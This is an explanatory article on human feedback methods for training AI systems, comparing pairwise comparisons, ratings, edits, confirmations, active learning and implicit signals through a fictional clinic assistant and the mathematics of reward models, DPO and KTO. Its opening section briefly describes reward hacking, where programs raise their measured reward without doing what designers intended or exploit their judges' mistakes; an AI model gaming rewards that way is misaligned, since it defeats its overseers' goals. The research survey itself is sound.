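# Choosing a human feedback method for AI systems: comparisons, edits, confirmations, active learning and implicit signals

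## The five methods and the seven situations

A feedback signal is anything a person does or says that an AI system records and uses to change its behaviour. Developers use these signals when they cannot write the goal down as a rule. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, though most people recognise one when they read it. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a numerical reward. Designers used to write the reward by hand, and this often went wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that chased intermediate rewards without reaching the actual goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program raises its measured reward without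 doing what the designers intended. Human judgement offered a partial remedy, first for simulated robots and Atari games and later for language models, but a program can also learn to exploit the mistakes of the people judging it.

An invented example helps to distinguish the different ways people can give feedback. A clinic has an assistant, a language model that drafts replies to patients' messages and has access to the booking system, where it can cancel appointments. The staff want to use feedback to steer the assistant's behavior.

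### The methods

In a pairwise comparison, a receptionist reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. If she puts four replies in order, she makes a pairwise ranking, which gives six comparisons. A rating is a score she gives to a single reply on a fixed scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information. Some early projects asked labellers to mark on an eight-step scale how strongly they preferred one answer, but then used only the choice itself.

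Under edit-then-approve, a nurse corrects the draft and releases it. If the clinic keeps both versions, it gets a good letter for the model to imitate. It also gets a comparison without asking for one, since the nurse presumably thinks her version is better than the draft. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) used pairs like this. Annotators marked the passages they disliked, and each pair consisted of an answer and a version in which a single edit had improved one of those passages. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices between two answers, though the test was small, with four people judging 263 comparisons on 40 prompts.

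A yes or no can be either a confirmation or a label. When the assistant proposes to cancel Mrs Hill's appointment on Tuesday and the cancellation runs only if the receptionist presses "yes", the receptionist's answer is a confirmation. When she gives a thumbs-down to a finished reply and the clinic stores it for training, her answer is a yes/no label. The closest method to confirmation in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey is the emergency stop, which lets a person halt an agent that is already acting. They class it as a supplement to other feedback, because stops are rare and carry little information about what the agent should have done instead. That is fair as an assessment of its value as training data, but it omits the value of preventing a mistaken action, such as cancelling Mrs Hill's appointment by mistake. A confirmation prevents such mistakes only if the receptionist is paying attention,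 and people who approve many requests tend to stop doing so.

Active learning lets an algorithm choose which examples people label. Suppose the nurse has time to label 50 of 5,000 messages. A random 50 would be mostly routine questions that the assistant already handles well. An active learner might instead train several versions of a model and give her the messages they disagree on most.

Implicit signals come from behaviour in ordinary use, such as when a receptionist sends one draft unchanged and deletes another, or a patient asks the same question again in different words. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that mouse movements in particular made it much easier to predict which answers people preferred. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a designer may also read silence as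 agreement. That would be risky at the clinic, because a patient who does not write again may be satisfied or may have found another doctor.

The five methods do different jobs, and the clinic could use all of them in one afternoon. Comparisons, edits, yes/no labels and implicit signals are kinds of data. Active learning is a rule for choosing what to ask about, so the nurse still has to compare, edit or say yes or no. A confirmation also stops an action immediately, whether or not anyone ever trains on the answer.

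### How feedback becomes training

After its initial training on web text, a language model does little but continue documents. Lambert gives the example of a large model at this stage that was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and some facts about the calendar. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to reproduce example outputs, teaches the model to answer and stop.

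Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the sequence that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They worked at OpenAI on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The example answers were for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. The team used the rankings, which covered outputs for 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score predicting how much people would like the answer. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used no human labelling. The language model answered a third set of 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

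The reward model makes the scheme practical because it can score far more answers than 40 contractors could read. It is also the scheme's weak point. If the contractors favored long answers, the reward model will score them higher, and the language model will learn to write needlessly long answers. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. But Ouyang and colleagues state that they fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, not to human values in general.

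Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning did slightly better in several comparisons, but DPO is still widely used because it is simpler, and the data often matter far more than the algorithm. If he is right about the data, the choice of what to ask people deserves more thought than it usually gets.

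The clinic could use the nurse's corrected letter as an example for supervised fine-tuning, or pair it with the original draft for DPO. Comparisons can be used to train a reward model or used directly in DPO. Yes/no labels can also be used for training, although Lambert notes that researchers have explored the algorithms for them less thoroughly. Before the clinic could use implicit signals, somebody would have to decide what an action such as deleting a draft means.

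### The situations

The most suitable method for the clinic depends on what it is short of and which risk is most serious. The clinic faces seven situations that differ in these two respects.

| Situation | What is scarce or dangerous | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning a language model | A standard that a program can check | Replies should be clear and kind, and no rule defines either |
| Safe fine-tuning | The chance to undo a mistake once it is in the model | Last month's letters go into training, and a few give an outdated dose |
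| Agentic side effects | The chance to undo an action | The assistant cancels the wrong appointment and another patient takes the slot |
| Scarce labels | Labels | A new travel service has only 30 labelled messages |
| Cheap labelling at high volume | Money | The archive holds 40,000 messages to sort into billing, bookings and medical questions |
| Expert work | Expertise | Only a doctor can tell whether a reply about blood thinners is safe |
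| Learning or reacting in real time | Time | The phone line fails at nine, and every draft still tells patients to ring |

Safe fine-tuning means further training that produces the wanted behaviour without adding harmful behaviour or weakening the model's existing safeguards. It is largely about which examples should never enter the training data, whereas alignment is about which outputs are better. A letter with a wrong dose is a problem for one patient, but in a training set it can affect replies to future patients, and nobody can simply delete it from the finished model.

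Agentic side effects are changes in the world that a model causes by acting through tools, and that the user did not ask for and would not have accepted. Unlike a bad draft, which the staff can throw away, a scan slot that somebody else has booked is hard to get back, and a patient who misses a scan because of this may never find out why.

The situations overlap. Replies about blood thinners need an expert to label them, so the clinic will have few labels for them. The real-time situation covers two different needs. The assistant must learn quickly that the phone line is down, and the receptionist must be able to react quickly when the assistant is about to cancel the wrong appointment. Retraining would be too slow for the second need and probably for the first.

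### What makes one method better than another

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and derived seven qualities of good feedback, including how much information an answer gives the model, how much effort it takes, and how consistent and unbiased it is. Six criteria, most of them similar to theirs, are enough to compare the methods here: information per answer, seconds of human time, skill required, delay, bias, and the harm done by a wrong answer.

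Feedback methods should be compared on both the information they provide and the time they take. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit and doesn't reveal the reason for the choice. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on such choices can reward the wrong feature, so a receptionist who chooses replies for their accuracy may end up teaching the model to use bullet points. An edit shows what was wrong and what should replace it, but takes longer. If the clinic produces 2,000 drafts a week, rating them with a thumbs up or down would take just under three hours at five seconds each, while editing them would take about 33 hours at a minute each.

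Those hours cost more when the work requires skill. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. That gap is a strong reason to use AI judgements for high-volume sorting. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but have a good deal of bias. This suggests using human time where a consistent error would do the most damage.

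Delay is the time between a person's answer and the resulting change in the system's behaviour. A confirmation has almost no delay. According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers must book people for mathematics or programming work weeks ahead. The buyer must then train the model.

Bias is error that is consistently in one direction. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a shared preference for long or flattering answers does not, so more labels from the same people only reinforce that preference in the model. Metz and colleagues add that people who rate outputs tend to give more positive than negative scores. Lambert's description of human data as low-bias is therefore best read as a comparison with AI judges.

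The seven qualities listed by Metz and colleagues do not include the harm done by a wrong answer. The omission makes sense for their purpose of learning from feedback, because one mislabelled pair among 33,000 will hardly matter. But a patient loses her appointment if someone wrongly answers "yes" to a cancellation. The catch rate, the share of bad outputs or actions that the reviewer stops, is therefore the figure to look at for confirmations and any other review that guards against damage.

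### Four kinds of evidence

Theory starts from an assumption about how people answer and works out what follows. Several results about preference models, for example, prove that a certain signal will never settle a certain question, however many answers the clinic collects. But theory can't show whether receptionists actually answer in the way it assumes.

Simulation replaces the person with a simulated user, a program or language model that gives the feedback. The experimenter then knows the right answer to every question and can repeat a test thousands of times. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that so many studies of new algorithms use simulation because real feedback is slow to collect and unreliable. But the result depends on the behaviour somebody wrote into the program. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, takes datasets that already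 have quality scores, splits the answers into good and bad, and generates clicks with a formula in which the simulated user always clicks on a good answer and clicks on a bad one half the time. A method that works well with such users may still fail with patients who rarely click on anything.

Experiments with people can measure behavior that simulations have to assume. Researchers can time the nurse, plant errors in the drafts and count how many she finds, and assign methods at random so that they can attribute a difference between groups to the method. But participants usually work for an hour or two on material that isn't their own, and no patient suffers if they approve a draft without checking it carefully. The share of errors they catch on the first afternoon may be a poor guide to the share they would catch in the sixth month.

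Field records come from products in daily use, over long periods and with real stakes, so they can show habits that form too slowly to appear in a laboratory session. But they mostly don't include the right answer. Suppose the clinic's log shows that the receptionist approved 97% of the cancellations the assistant proposed. She might have approved that many because the assistant was reliable or because she had stopped reading the proposals. To tell which, somebody would have to check how many of the proposed cancellations were mistakes.

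## What comparisons, ratings and yes/no labels reveal: theory and simulation

A receptionist who prefers reply A to reply B has not said how much better A is, so a training algorithm needs a rule that connects her choice to a score. Most algorithms take the rule from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every reply a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

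P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, each wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The model therefore allows for mistakes, which are most likely when two replies are nearly equal in quality.

### From choices to training losses

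Training a reward model means finding the scores under which people's actual choices were most probable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the standard loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of many independent choices is a product, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum that a computer can process one comparison at a time. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the receptionist chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. In the second case, training pushes A's score down and B's up. When the reward model already scores the chosen option five points higher, the loss is below 0.01 and training on that pair barely changes the model.

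The DPO loss comes from the same formula by a substitution. It uses the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let q(A) be the probability that the starting model writes reply A, p(A) the probability after training, and β a number that sets the size of the penalty. The best balance between a high score and a small penalty has an exact solution:

p(A) = q(A) · e^(r(A)/β) / Z

Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its score, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every reply the model could possibly write. But the equation can also run the other way, from probabilities to scores:

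r(A) = β log(p(A)/q(A)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every reply to a given message, so it drops out of the difference r(A) − r(B). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) identifies this cancellation as the step that makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(p(preferred)/q(preferred)) − β log(p(rejected)/q(rejected)))

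With β at 0.1, a one-point difference means that training has multiplied the preferred reply's probability, relative to the rejected one's, by about 22,000. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so in a 100-word reply, a relative gain of about 10.5% on each word is enough to produce this difference.

With both losses, if every recorded choice between A and B favours A, the best-fitting difference is infinite, because σ never reaches 100%. When a dataset contains each pair only once, every pair looks unanimous. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that DPO tends to overfit in such cases, and describes a variant, identity preference optimization, that uses a squared loss instead of the logarithm.

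### The missing zero point

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 for two replies about blood thinners give a 73% chance that the first one wins, and so do scores of −5 and −6. Both replies might be safe to send in the first case, and a doctor might reject both in the second, but the clinic couldn't tell the two cases apart by collecting more comparisons.

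The constant can even differ from message to message. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that two sets of scores predict the same choices and lead to the same trained model if they differ only by a constant for each message. So developers can usually manage without a zero point, because when a model has to answer, it matters only which answer is best.

The gap matters once sending nothing is an option. If the clinic wants the assistant to send good drafts itself and pass the others to the nurse, it has to know which drafts are good enough. It could add "pass this to the nurse" to the options that people compare, which would put a fixed reference point on the scale, or it could collect yes/no labels. In the simplest model of such a label, the chance of a yes is σ(r(A) − t), where t is the score at which the person is undecided. Two replies that both get a no probably both score below t, which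 a comparison between them could not have shown. A rating works the same way, with a threshold between each pair of adjacent steps on the rating scale.

Yes/no labels also contain comparisons, since a reply that got a yes is presumably better than one that got a no. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes Binary Classifier Optimization, which relies on this and trains a model to separate thumbs-up replies from thumbs-down ones. Its loss is provably an upper bound on the DPO loss, so a model that learns to separate the two groups well must also learn to rank them.

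The threshold t depends on the rater. A strict nurse rejects drafts that a lenient one would send, and the same nurse may be stricter on some days than others. Comparisons cancel any constant that applies equally to both drafts, so they remove the rater's bias but also the zero point. A clinic that needs the zero point therefore has to deal with the bias as well.

### How many bits an answer carries

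A yes/no label or a comparison of two replies carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A rating from 1 to 10 carries up to log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. Four replies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries up to log2(24), or about 4.6 bits. The ranking contains six pairwise comparisons but carries less than six bits, because some comparisons follow from others. For example, if A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C.

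These are maximums, and predictable answers provide much less information. If the reward model already correctly gives A a 95% chance of winning, the receptionist's choice provides less than 0.3 bits on average. Errors also reduce the information. If she picks the worse reply 10% of the time, a question that could have provided a full bit provides about 0.53 bits, and at 25% it provides only 0.19. A ten-point rating could therefore be less informative than a comparison if people make larger errors when rating.

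### When comparing beats scoring

People can be more accurate when they compare two things directly than when they score each one separately. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues had paid online workers judge the distances between pairs of cities. When workers estimated each distance, the orderings derived from their estimates were wrong 46% of the time, while workers who compared the distances directly were wrong 17% of the time. Scores would contain all the information in a comparison if people compared things by scoring each one and subtracting, but apparently they don't. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed these experiments and found stronger evidence of a gap between direct and derived comparisons in the more subjective tasks, such as judging advertising taglines. Judging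 whether a reply is kind is presumably more like judging a tagline than estimating a distance.

Shah and colleagues then worked out how much less noisy a comparison has to be. In their model every item has a true quality. A score is that quality plus a random error with standard deviation s. A comparison shows only which of two items came out ahead, after a random error with standard deviation c has shifted the difference between them. (The errors follow a bell curve, which gives a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model.) Suppose people make n judgements, spread evenly over d items, and a statistician uses the best possible method to estimate the qualities. In the worst case, the average squared error per item is:

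- with scores, (d/n) · s²
- with comparisons, somewhere between 0.0008κ · (d/n) · c² and (5/κ²) · (d/n) · c²

Here κ is a number below 1/4 that shrinks as the true qualities spread further apart relative to c. The factor d/n appears in both lines, so the better format does not depend on how many items there are or how many judgements the clinic collects. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later analysis, also finds that only the two noise levels and the range of the true qualities matter. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few replies whose quality the clinic already knows, measuring the errors, and using the less noisy format if the difference is large enough.

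But the theorem's bounds are too far apart to show how large is large enough. Even with κ at 1/4, comparing is certain to be more accurate only if a score has 80 times the error variance of a comparison, and scoring only if a score has less than a five-thousandth of it. Practically every real task lies in between. The test on real answers is more informative, though it covers just three tasks. For city distances, where scores were much noisier, estimates from five workers' comparisons had about half the squared error of estimates from five workers' scores (0.168 against 0.330). For counting spelling mistakes, where the formats were about equally noisy, scores had very slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358).

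The error also depends on which pairs are compared. Suppose the receptionists compare billing replies with each other and booking replies with each other, but only one pair links the two groups. That pair is then the only direct evidence of how the groups compare, and the error bound of Shah and colleagues grows with the cube of the number of replies instead of the square. Preference data for language models are a more extreme case, since people normally compare answers to the same prompt and no pair links one prompt to another. Comparing answers across prompts then depends entirely on the reward model's ability to generalise.

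*When Less Is More* (2025) shows that when people grade how much better the preferred reply is, discarding the grades and keeping only which reply they preferred can significantly improve the ranking estimated from their answers. This gives some support to the early projects that discarded their eight-step grades.

### Training on yes/no labels

DPO needs two replies to the same message, but a thumbs-down button labels one reply at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for such single labels. It is named after two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. According to the theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further step from that point matters less to them. They also feel losses more strongly than gains, by a factor of 2.25 for the median person in the original experiments.

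KTO starts from the same quantity as DPO, log(p(A)/q(A)), which measures how much training has raised the probability of reply A. DPO compares it with the same quantity for the rejected reply. KTO has no rejected reply, so it uses a reference point z, the average of this quantity over the replies the model itself would write. The value of a reply is then:

- for a reply with a yes, σ(β(log(p(A)/q(A)) − z))
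- for a reply with a no, σ(β(z − log(p(A)/q(A))))

The loss is 1 minus this value, averaged over all labels. Training raises the probability of good replies and lowers that of bad ones. But if the model drifts away from its starting point in general, z rises too, and the value of good replies doesn't increase. Calculating z exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing messages with replies to other messages in the same batch.

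Because σ is flat at both ends, replies far from the reference point have little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this protects against wrong labels, since a reply that is very hard to learn may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that KTO can also ignore hard examples that are labeled correctly.

KTO assumes that a person judges a reply against what the model usually writes, and that differences matter less the further they are from that reference point. By default, it gives good and bad replies equal weight rather than assuming that losses matter more than gains. Developers can change the weights, mainly to correct an imbalance in the data. If there are ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, the recommended weight for each thumbs-up is 10 to 15 times that of each thumbs-down.

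The shape of the curve affects the results. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with one closer to DPO's, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 11 points. This is evidence that the curve matters in training, but not that it describes how readers judge text. The team writes that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

In the KTO team's own tests, on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. On GSM8K it scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO. One model still did better than its DPO counterpart after the team discarded 90% of the good examples. But the team made the yes/no labels for these experiments by splitting preference pairs instead of collecting them from people. They counted the preferred answer as good and the rejected one as bad, an assumption they call naive. A rejected answer may be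 acceptable, and a preferred one may only be the better of two bad ones, so the split labels lack the zero point between good and bad that real yes/no labels would add.

They also tried keeping only one answer per prompt, which removed any pairing from the data. With GPT-4 as judge, KTO's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO's. The margin of error was nearly 4 points, so this is better read as a tie, although KTO used 72% less data.

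Later comparisons are mixed:

- *RePO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, lists twelve results for each algorithm from automatic tests of chat quality. KTO is behind DPO on ten of them, by up to 11 points.
- *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) built the data for both methods from one pool of computer programs and labelled each program by whether it passed its tests. On seven scores, the two methods never differed by more than 0.012.
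- *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) split pairs for KTO as Ethayarajh and colleagues had done. All the algorithms it tried worked on emotional-support conversations, and some did better than DPO.

During each training step, KTO treats z as a fixed number, although z depends on the model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that training therefore does not strictly minimise the stated loss, which could in principle prevent convergence. It also criticises KTO for having an extra setting to tune.

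Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the data are already yes/no labels, especially unbalanced ones, and DPO when the data are pairs with few errors and contradictions. The later results give no reason to disagree. For pairs with many contradictions they also recommend KTO, but their argument is weaker. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but the starting model is 100 times more likely to write B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with β at 0.1, the model DPO aims for will still write B more often, whereas a KTO step makes A more likely relative to B. But DPO also makes A more likely relative to B, by a factor of about 58 in this example. That isn't enough to make A more likely than B, and the proof doesn't show that KTO would do so either.

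### One model for every signal

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea behind Bradley-Terry to almost anything a person does. Writing about robots, they propose treating every signal as a choice from a set of options, including options the person never saw listed. To interpret a signal, a designer has to decide what the options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for. The chance that the person picks an option is proportional to e^(βr), where r is the score of the behaviour it stands for. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, from choosing at random when β is zero to never erring when it is very high. With two options and β at 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

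| Signal | The options | What they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | Themselves |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | Themselves |
| Improvement | The robot's behaviour and the person's better version | Themselves |
| Switching off | Press the button, or leave the robot alone | Stopping at that point, or carrying on as planned |
| Reward or punishment | Plus or minus | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
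| State of a room | All the states the room could be in | What people must have done to leave it that way |

An edited draft is an improvement in this sense, so the original and edited drafts form a preference pair. A confirmation resembles the off switch. When the receptionist says no to cancelling Mrs Hill's appointment, she chooses doing nothing over cancelling, and the clinic can store that choice as an ordinary comparison.

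The row on reward and punishment affects how to interpret a yes/no label. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. If receptionists do the same, a thumbs-down means "worse than I expected". Yes/no labels then still have the zero point that comparisons lack, but it shifts with the receptionists' expectations. After a year with a good assistant, staff may reject drafts they would have welcomed in the first week. KTO's reference point also moves, but it follows the model's own replies rather than the staff's expectations.

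Treating all signals alike makes it possible to combine them. Suppose the clinic thinks its patients are equally likely to value warmth or brevity, and a patient prefers a warm reply to a brief one. The warm reply scores one point higher than the brief one if patients value warmth, and one point lower if they value brevity. The patient's choice then raises the probability that patients value warmth from 50% to 73%. A second signal of the same strength in favour of warmth, such as a thumbs-up or an edit, raises it to 88%. This assumes that the two signals are independent once the patients' values are fixed, which would be false if the same patient gave both in the same bad mood.

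The approach also needs the right β and the right options, which is its weak point. A receptionist who approves cancellations without reading them has a β near zero, so her approvals give almost no information about whether the cancellations are correct. A program that assumes a high β will still treat each approval as firm evidence. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer who cannot observe the options may get them wrong. For example, a patient's silence suggests that nothing is wrong only if she would have complained about a problem.

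A designer can use the same formula to choose which kind of feedback to ask for next, by estimating how much each kind would reveal. In Jeon and colleagues' small simulations, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustments. They note that a designer could also account for how much of the person's time each kind takes.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

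*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these signals, using feedback generated by a program. There were ten simulated tasks: six in which a jointed body walks, runs, hops or swims, one with a robot arm, and three in which a car drives in traffic. Each task has a true reward that the computer can calculate. The team trained expert agents on this reward, then collected 10,000 stretches of behaviour, each up to 50 steps long, from agents at different stages of training.

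| Feedback | What a person would do | How the program did it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score a stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10 | Divided the range of true rewards into ten bands of equal width |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two stretches | Picked the one with the higher true reward and left out near-ties |
| Demonstration | Show how to do it well | Recorded the best expert agent and ranked its behaviour above random behaviour |
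| Correction | Improve on a given stretch | Let the best expert start from the same point and kept its version if it earned more |
| Description | Score a type of situation and action | Grouped similar moments and took the average reward of each group |
| Descriptive preference | Say which of two types is better | Compared the average rewards of two groups |

For each kind of feedback, the team trained a reward model, then trained a new agent using only that model's scores as its reward. They evaluated the agent by the true reward and repeated the experiment with five sets of feedback.

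When feedback was error-free, some kinds produced agents as good as the experts in three of the tasks. In others, such as the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", all kinds did much worse than training on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally performed best, although demonstrations were best for the swimmer. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons throughout, and Metz and colleagues conclude that the presumed superiority of comparisons is questionable.

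The result for descriptions is less surprising than it looks, because each description in this experiment is a number for one of 10,000 groups of similar moments, taken almost directly from the true reward. A person who could supply those numbers would practically have written the reward function already. Metz and colleagues say that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

How closely a reward model agreed with the true reward was a poor guide to how well the agent performed, which matters for anyone who checks a reward model before using it. In the humanoid task, agents came close to expert level with reward models that tracked the true reward badly, while in the ant task the reward models tracked it well and the agents still fell short. Agreement was mostly close for reward models trained on ratings or comparisons, and much weaker for those trained on demonstrations and corrections.

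The team then added errors to the feedback. They shifted the true rewards at random before computing the ratings and preferences, so two stretches of similar quality switched order more often than two very different ones. For demonstrations, they altered the recorded positions and actions. Descriptions were the most robust to these errors. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward, though the agents often still performed surprisingly well. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

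Averaging the scores of all six reward models matched the best single type of feedback for the running "half-cheetah" but was no better than average for the two-legged walker. Weighting each reward model by its confidence did not fix this inconsistency. In preliminary runs on the half-cheetah, every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone, so combining a careful selection may work better than combining all six.

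Simulated feedback leaves out differences between these methods that matter in an office. The program rated every stretch on one fixed scale, whereas people's standards drift and some people are stricter than others. It also derived its comparisons from the same true rewards as its ratings, so the ratings contained all the information in the comparisons and more. That assumption failed when Shah and colleagues tested it on people. Metz and colleagues also note that their bell-curve model of errors is simple and may underestimate slips and misunderstandings, and that nobody has yet extended the comparison to language models.

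The experiment also used 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback, regardless of how much effort each example took. If a comparison takes five seconds and a correction takes a minute, a person could make twelve comparisons in the time it takes to make one correction. Giving each method equal time instead might have changed their ranking.

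## What an edit reveals: theory and simulated users

An edit gives a developer a draft, a corrected version and a measurable amount of work between the two. Suppose the clinic's phone line has failed and the assistant drafts the reply "Kindly be advised that your scan is on Tuesday. Ring us to confirm." The nurse changes it to "Your scan is on Tuesday. Reply to this message to confirm." The developer can train on this correction in three ways.

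### An example, a preference or a cost

The simplest way is to treat the nurse's version as an example to imitate. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it ignores the draft. With p as the probability that the model in training writes a given reply, the loss is:

loss = −log p(edited reply)

The developer can also treat the correction as a preference and use both versions in the DPO loss. This requires only that the nurse's version be better than the draft, whereas imitation requires it to be good.

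Finally, the developer can treat the correction as a cost. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Counted in words, the nurse deleted four, substituted two and inserted two, so the draft cost 8. The developer trains a cost model f to predict the cost c of a draft:

loss = (f(draft) − c)²

Reinforcement learning then looks for a model whose replies A have a low predicted cost, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model q. It minimises the average of:

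f(A) + β log(p(A)/q(A))

Unlike a comparison, a cost has a zero point, because a draft that nobody changes costs nothing.

Imitation and preference learning can have different effects, because a correction usually repeats much of the draft. Seven of the eleven words in the nurse's correction were already in the draft. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) examined this with human corrections of machine translations. Training a model to imitate the corrections also made the uncorrected translations more likely, although the model was not trained on them. Preference training widened the gap in likelihood between the two versions.

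### A theory of how people edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, worked out what a model can learn from each reading. Their ideal model strikes the best balance between needing few edits and staying close to the starting model. Let c(A) be the average edit distance when people receive reply A. The ideal probabilities then have the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with a cost in place of a score:

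p*(A) = q(A) · e^(−c(A)/β) / Z

The theory's main assumption is about the people who edit. Let u(A→B) be the chance that somebody who receives A turns it into B. Misra and colleagues assume what they call the balance equation:

u(A→B) / u(B→A) = p*(B) / p*(A)

If the ideal model is nine times as likely to write B as A, people must edit A into B nine times as often as B into A. Some edits may therefore make a reply worse, just as some choices in the Bradley-Terry model favour the worse reply.

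The balance equation in fact leads back to Bradley-Terry. There are two ways for A and B to end up as a pair in the clinic's records. The starting model may write A and somebody changes it to B, which has probability q(A) · u(A→B), or it may write B and somebody changes it to A, which has probability q(B) · u(B→A). Given such a pair, the chance that B is the corrected version is:

q(A) · u(A→B) / (q(A) · u(A→B) + q(B) · u(B→A))

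The balance equation lets us replace u(A→B) with p*(B) and u(B→A) with p*(A). When we then insert the formula for p*, the starting probabilities and Z cancel, which leaves:

P(B is the corrected version) = σ((c(A) − c(B)) / β)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with −c/β as the score. If people change 8 words of A and 2 of B on average, and β is 3, then B is the corrected version in 88% of such pairs. This result is a reason to use DPO on edits, even though DPO normally learns from two replies that a model wrote independently.

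Misra and colleagues also assume that people have at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the best possible reply. A high γ means that people usually correct drafts fully.

Both assumptions are demanding. If the nurse sometimes deletes "Kindly be advised that", the balance equation requires her to sometimes insert it into a clean reply, which no nurse would do. Misra and colleagues give an example in which their assumptions hold, but it is very artificial. A user picks replies at random, with extra weight on the best one, and the edit distance records only whether the text changed. The example proves that the assumptions are consistent with each other, but it's no evidence that people edit this way.

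### How much data each reading needs

Imitation can at best teach the model to write what people produce after editing. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing reduces the distance between the model and the ideal to at most (1 − γ) times what it was. If the distance starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.8, at most 0.1 remains. If γ is 0.1, as much as 0.45 may remain, and collecting more edits of the same drafts won't help. The clinic could reduce the distance further by retraining the model, collecting edits of its new drafts and retraining again. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds would bring the distance down to about 0.17 or less, apart from errors due to limited data.

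The guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on γ. With enough pairs, DPO's error can become as small as the developer likes, even if people correct only part of what is wrong. But the number of pairs it needs depends on coverage, which is how well the collected pairs represent the replies the trained model will write. If the pairs are all about bookings and the model also has to answer questions about blood thinners, DPO may need far more pairs.

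Learning from cost doesn't require full corrections or the balance equation. It works with little data if the cost follows a simple rule, such as a weighted sum of a few features, and the starting model writes good replies fairly often. Misra and colleagues did not test it because their version has to calculate, for every reply, the highest cost consistent with the data, which is impractical.

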